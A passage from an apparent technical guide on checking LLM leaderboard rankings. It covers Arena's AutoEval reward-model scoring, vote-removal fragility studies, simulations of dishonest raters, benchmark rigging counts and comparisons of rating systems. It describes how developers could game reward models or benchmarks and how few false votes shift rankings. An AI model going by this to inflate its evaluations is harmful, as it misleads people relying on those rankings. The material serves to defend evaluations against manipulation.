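Arena (2026) introduced its own automatic votes on July 30 in *Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards*. AutoEval gives a new model a score in under an hour, before people have had time to vote. A reward model trained on millions of Arena votes takes their place:

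1. The system samples real prompts from the platform, each with another model's reply.
2. The new model answers the same prompts.
3. The reward model scores both replies and turns the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these probabilities with the human votes on other models and calculates a score in the usual way.

The board labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted. Arena reports that its reward model for text predicts human votes 8% to 10% more accurately than general-purpose model judges such as GPT-5.

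To test the system, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The AutoEval rankings correlated with human rankings at above 0.98. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the model with the higher human score more than 90% of the time when the scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15.

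These results support using AutoEval to shortlist models, as Arena suggests, but not to decide the top places. Neighbouring scores there are often only a few points apart, and a correlation across a wide range of models is weak evidence about how to order models that close together.

AutoEval also inherits the preferences of Arena's voters, including any bias toward a certain style, and any effects of past manipulation. A developer could train a model to score well on a similar reward model, and Arena's announcement reports no test of this. Human votes can correct an inflated score later, but only where people rate the outputs lower than the reward model does.

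## Checking a ranking before relying on it

Even with careful raters and a sound rule, a ranking can depend on one or two judgements. An organiser can check for this by changing the data or the rule slightly and recalculating the ranking. Most of these checks need no new ratings and take minutes.

### Removing a few judgements

In the example with seven raters, the organiser can leave out each rater in turn.

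| Rater removed | Median of A | Median of B | Median of C | Winner, with the usual judgment as tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 1, 2, 3 or 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | B |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | A and B still tie |

Removing rater 1 lowers A's median from 4 to 3, so B wins without a tie-break. The median drops partly because six ratings have two middle values and the protocol takes the lower one. Removing two raters at a time avoids this problem, since five ratings have only one middle value. A and B still tie in 15 of the 21 cases, but in the other six A drops to last place and C ties with B.

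A leaderboard has far too many votes to try every combination. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to remove 57 votes from 57,000. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Jenny Huang, Yunyi Shen and colleagues at MIT and IBM use a shortcut:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take two models with close scores and estimate how much the gap between them would change without each vote.
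3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, up to a set limit.
4. Fit the model again and see whether the order has changed.

For step 2, removing vote *n* changes the lead of model *i* over model *j* by roughly

−(*eᵢ* − *eⱼ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *xₙ* (*yₙ* − *pₙ*).

Here *xₙ* identifies the two models in the vote, *eᵢ* − *eⱼ* selects model *i*'s lead over model *j*, and *H* measures how much information the votes give about each model's strength. The result *yₙ* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *pₙ* is the predicted chance of a win. Upsets therefore have the most effect, and if a model had a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times the effect of a win.

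On one Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 votes (0.003%) swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. On MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Jenny Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert raters and carefully designed questions. But it has only six models, so each pair has about 224 votes on average, compared with 29 for the 64 models in the Arena data. The size of the lead matters too. With the second-placed model excluded, overturning the Arena leader required removing 38 votes.

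Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search and also tried reversing votes. The table shows the smallest number of changes each team found that would replace the leader.

| Data | Votes or games | Removals, Jenny Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
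|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, human raters | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |

The tenfold difference for web development shows how much such a search can miss. Refitting confirms every change of leader the search finds, but the search may miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the leader, especially if those votes matter only in combination. Failing to find any set that changes the leader is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is safe.

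Fragility alone does not show that a ranking was manipulated, because a few results can decide the order of any two closely matched competitors, as the basketball data show. In both of the decisive Arena votes, a version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model, although GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answers clearly better. Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author, suggests in MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better. Permanently deleting the votes would be a mistake, because the search selects them for their effect on the result, whether or not they are wrong.

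Random removal is a much milder test. When Jenny Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the votes at random, the Arena leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and the leaders in their other datasets never changed. A change of order also means less when the scores were already too close to separate. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore tried counting a swap only if the two models' margins of error no longer overlapped afterwards. Producing such a swap took 13 times as many changes on average, though several datasets still failed the test.

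An organiser should also check whether the ranking changes after removing whole groups of judgements, since votes from one person or on one topic may share a fault. *DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models on building data dashboards, leaves out one topic at a time, and no model moves more than two places. Outsiders cannot leave out one voter at a time on Arena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that the vote data do not identify voters, and one person may have cast several votes.

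### Simulating dishonest raters

Removing a rater shows how much the result depends on that person's honest opinion. A dishonest rater can distort the result more than a missing one, so the organiser should also test the ranking by replacing the scores of one, two and then three raters with those that would distort it most.

No simulation is needed to find how far dishonest raters can move a median. With an odd number *n* of raters, the median is the *m*th lowest rating, where *m* = (*n* + 1)/2. If *d* raters are dishonest, they can move the median at most to the (*m* − *d*)th or the (*m* + *d*)th lowest rating.

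| Dishonest raters | Median of A | Median of B | Median of C | Mean of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 4 | 3 to 4 | 3.29 to 4.14 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 2.71 to 4.43 |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 2.29 to 4.71 |

Whether the median or the mean is steadier can depend on how many raters are dishonest. One dishonest rater can lower A's median by a full grade but its mean by only 0.57. Three can lower the mean to 2.29 but the median only to 3.

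Small changes in scores can still decide the winner. If rater 1 gave A and B a 1 and C a 5, C would tie with B at 4 and win by the usual judgment. The organiser should therefore record which candidates could win as well as how far each score could move.

*Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) defines the *margin of victory* as the smallest number of votes that must change to alter the outcome. This number can mislead because it ignores how much each voter would have to change. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) notes that small changes of mind are more likely than large ones. In the example, B wins outright if rater 3 lowers A by one grade, while at least two raters must change their scores for A to win outright on medians.

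Checking a leaderboard built on pairwise votes requires simulating false votes. For each of three models, Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes in their Arena data with votes for that model. The models rose from 21st place to 17th, from 39th to 28th and from 36th to 29th. When only 1% of votes were replaced, the first model fell from 21st to 23rd, even though the false votes favoured it. Chance probably explains the fall, so an organiser should repeat each simulation many times and report both the typical and the largest change.

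The number of corrupted inputs a ranking can withstand also depends on the rule used to combine them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each test in a benchmark as a voter. It calculates how many tests a developer would have to train a chosen model on to rank it first overall, assuming that training on a test can put the model first on that test. On a benchmark with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the typical model would need training on 12 tests under the median or pairwise majority, 13 under the mean and 22 under the average win rate, which is equivalent to the Borda count.

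The win rate is harder to manipulate here than a majority vote. Suppose the leader beats 95% of the other models on an average test and the chosen model beats 50%. If the chosen model comes first on *k* of the 24 tests, its average reaches 95% only when (*k* + 0.5(24 − *k*))/24 ≥ 0.95, so *k* must be at least 22. To win a majority, it would need to come first on only about half the tests. The win rate does not offer the same protection against clones, which can change a Borda ranking without corrupting any vote.

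### Recalculating under another rule

The organiser can also keep the ratings and change how the protocol combines them. In the example, A comes first under the Borda count and Copeland's rule. B comes first under the usual judgment, the third-lowest rating and the median with evenly spaced fixed votes. A and B tie under the mean and the plain median. Readers learn more from the range of ranks, 1–2 for A and B and 2–3 for C, than from any one of these rankings.

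More data may not narrow the range, because the rules measure different things. Hariri and colleagues note that ranking methods need not converge on the same order as the number of questions or attempts grows. A narrow range also doesn't show that the votes are good. If most raters favour long answers, for example, every rule may produce the same wrong winner. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found that in simulations with 50 items, the Borda count, the Bradley–Terry model and a third method were almost equally accurate, and that accuracy depended mainly on the quality of the comparisons.

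*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compared four rating systems: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain method. Glicko gives each score an uncertainty estimate that shrinks as votes arrive. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models and tend to go toward winners. The study used one dataset from Arena, with 244,978 votes spread unevenly over 57 models, and another called SLAM, with 2,858 votes spread almost evenly over 11.

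Researchers checked whether the final ranking kept three models in order whenever the first had beaten the second and the second had beaten the third. They also hid a quarter of the votes and scored how well each ranking system predicted them, with 1 as a perfect score.

| System | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
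| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets in which some models have many more votes than others, and Bradley–Terry for small datasets or large, balanced ones. They advise against Elo because its rankings changed with its settings, although its predictions were good. Two runs of Elo ranked a pair of models differently even after averaging over 10,000 random orders of the votes. In Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, Daynauth adds that chess games have a logical order because players' skills change over a career, whereas an AI model stays the same between releases.

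The case against Elo is stronger than the case for Glicko. The prediction score, which compares expected and actual wins for each pair, is lenient. If a system predicts that a model will win 50 of 100 votes and the model wins 60, the score is still about 0.91, so a gap between 0.82 and 0.88 is hard to interpret. Glicko also kept the right order in far fewer Arena cases than Bradley–Terry did. With margins of error, a Bradley–Terry fit also lets readers see when a model's rating is uncertain because it has few votes. An organiser could therefore keep Bradley–Terry as the main ranking and use Glicko as a check.

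### Planting repeated and known items

Recalculation cannot correct a fault that affects all the ratings. To test the raters, the organiser has to plant some items before rating starts.

One check is to repeat earlier pairs with the two outputs in the opposite order. Suppose the organiser repeats ten pairs and expects the same choice at least eight times. A rater who picks at random has a 5.5% chance of passing, and a rater with a 90% chance of repeating each choice has a 7% chance of failing. Repeats expose guessing and order effects, but not bias, since a rater who always prefers the longer answer will pass easily.

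Items of known quality can expose some biases. An organiser could plant a long summary with an invented figure beside a short, accurate one. *Spot The Bot* (2020) used a similar method with raters who judged whether each speaker in a conversation was a person or a chatbot. The researchers knew the answers, so they could score each rater. Average accuracy in three sets of conversations was 63% to 77%, and 8% to 23% of raters scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Removing every rater who scored below 75% left the ranking of the chatbots stable.

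A dishonest rater can pass a test based on planted items by answering honestly whenever their favourite isn't involved, so the planted items should look like the rest. The organiser should also set the pass mark before seeing how it affects the ranking. On public boards, organisers can combine planted items with the checks for suspicious voting patterns described earlier.

### Estimating how reliable each rater is

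Without planted items, a statistical model can estimate reliability from the votes. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, give each rater *r* a reliability *qᵣ* between 0 and 1. The rater makes an informed choice with probability *qᵣ* and otherwise flips a coin:

*P*(*r* prefers *i* to *j*) = *qᵣ* *P*(*i* beats *j*) + (1 − *qᵣ*)/2.

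The software alternates between estimating the chance that each vote was informed and using these chances as weights to update the candidates' strengths and the raters' reliability.

The researchers tested the method on compressed images, with the uncompressed original included as a known best item. With unscreened raters alone, their method was the only one of three to rank the original first. It picked the same winner in 62% of resampled datasets, compared with 33% and 24% for the others. With screened raters, all three methods did so about 99% of the time, so the extra model adds little when the raters are good.

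The danger is that the software measures reliability by agreement with everyone else. Suppose the current scores give one medical answer a 90% chance of beating another, and a doctor with a reliability of 0.8 votes the other way. The estimated chance that this vote was informed is

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44.

If the doctor disagrees in this way on every pair and the scores stay fixed, the doctor's estimated reliability falls to 0.44, then 0.14, then 0.03, so the software would soon treat an expert's judgments as random guesses. These figures leave out the prior assumptions that Aczel and colleagues use to moderate the estimates.

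The same can happen to people who want something different from a chatbot. Haghtalab and colleagues give the example of users who value safety and users who value warmth. Before reducing anyone's weight, an organiser can check whether the low-scoring raters agree with one another, which an honest minority will do and random guessers won't. A coordinated group of dishonest raters will also agree, so someone has to read a sample of the low-scoring raters' votes.

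Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing raters' overall rankings of the models instead of their individual votes, because people who disagree about one answer often agree about which models are better. They also suggest asking raters for reasons, which may discourage careless voting. Publishing the ranking with and without the adjustment is safest, whatever method the organiser uses.

### What to publish

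An organiser should fix and publish the other rules before rating starts, as with tie-breaks. These include the aggregation rule, the grounds for excluding raters, the number of judgements and the checks to be run afterwards. If a fault forces a change later, the organiser should report the results under both the old and new rules.

Each score should come with an uncertainty interval. These intervals are commonly computed with the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing votes and recalculates the scores. Votes on the same task are not independent, so the bootstrap should draw whole tasks, as *DashArena* does. *DashArena* also reports that two other aggregation rules give the same order, and that weighting topics equally swaps only two models whose intervals overlap. Intervals show only the effect of chance, so they can be narrow and still wrong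 if all raters share a bias.

Candidates should stay tied when the evidence doesn't show which is better. In the example, the organiser should report A and B as joint leaders. If someone needs a single winner, the organiser can apply the tie-break and say that it decided the result. When a ranking is fragile, Oyarhoseini and colleagues recommend reporting it cautiously, collecting more data where it would help most, or delaying the update.

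The organiser should release the votes so that others can repeat the checks. Replacing each voter's identity with a random code would let outsiders remove one voter at a time. The organiser should also remove personal details from the prompts, since those details could reveal who wrote them.

Open data also help manipulators, who can use the same search to find the most effective false votes. In simulations by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, moving a chosen model into or out of a top group took about 74 votes on average with this search, compared with 92 with an earlier method. Zhao and colleagues note that Arena does not publish exactly how it selects pairs, possibly to deter gaming. A reasonable compromise is to publish the aggregation rule in full, keep the details of fraud detection private and release the votes after a delay.
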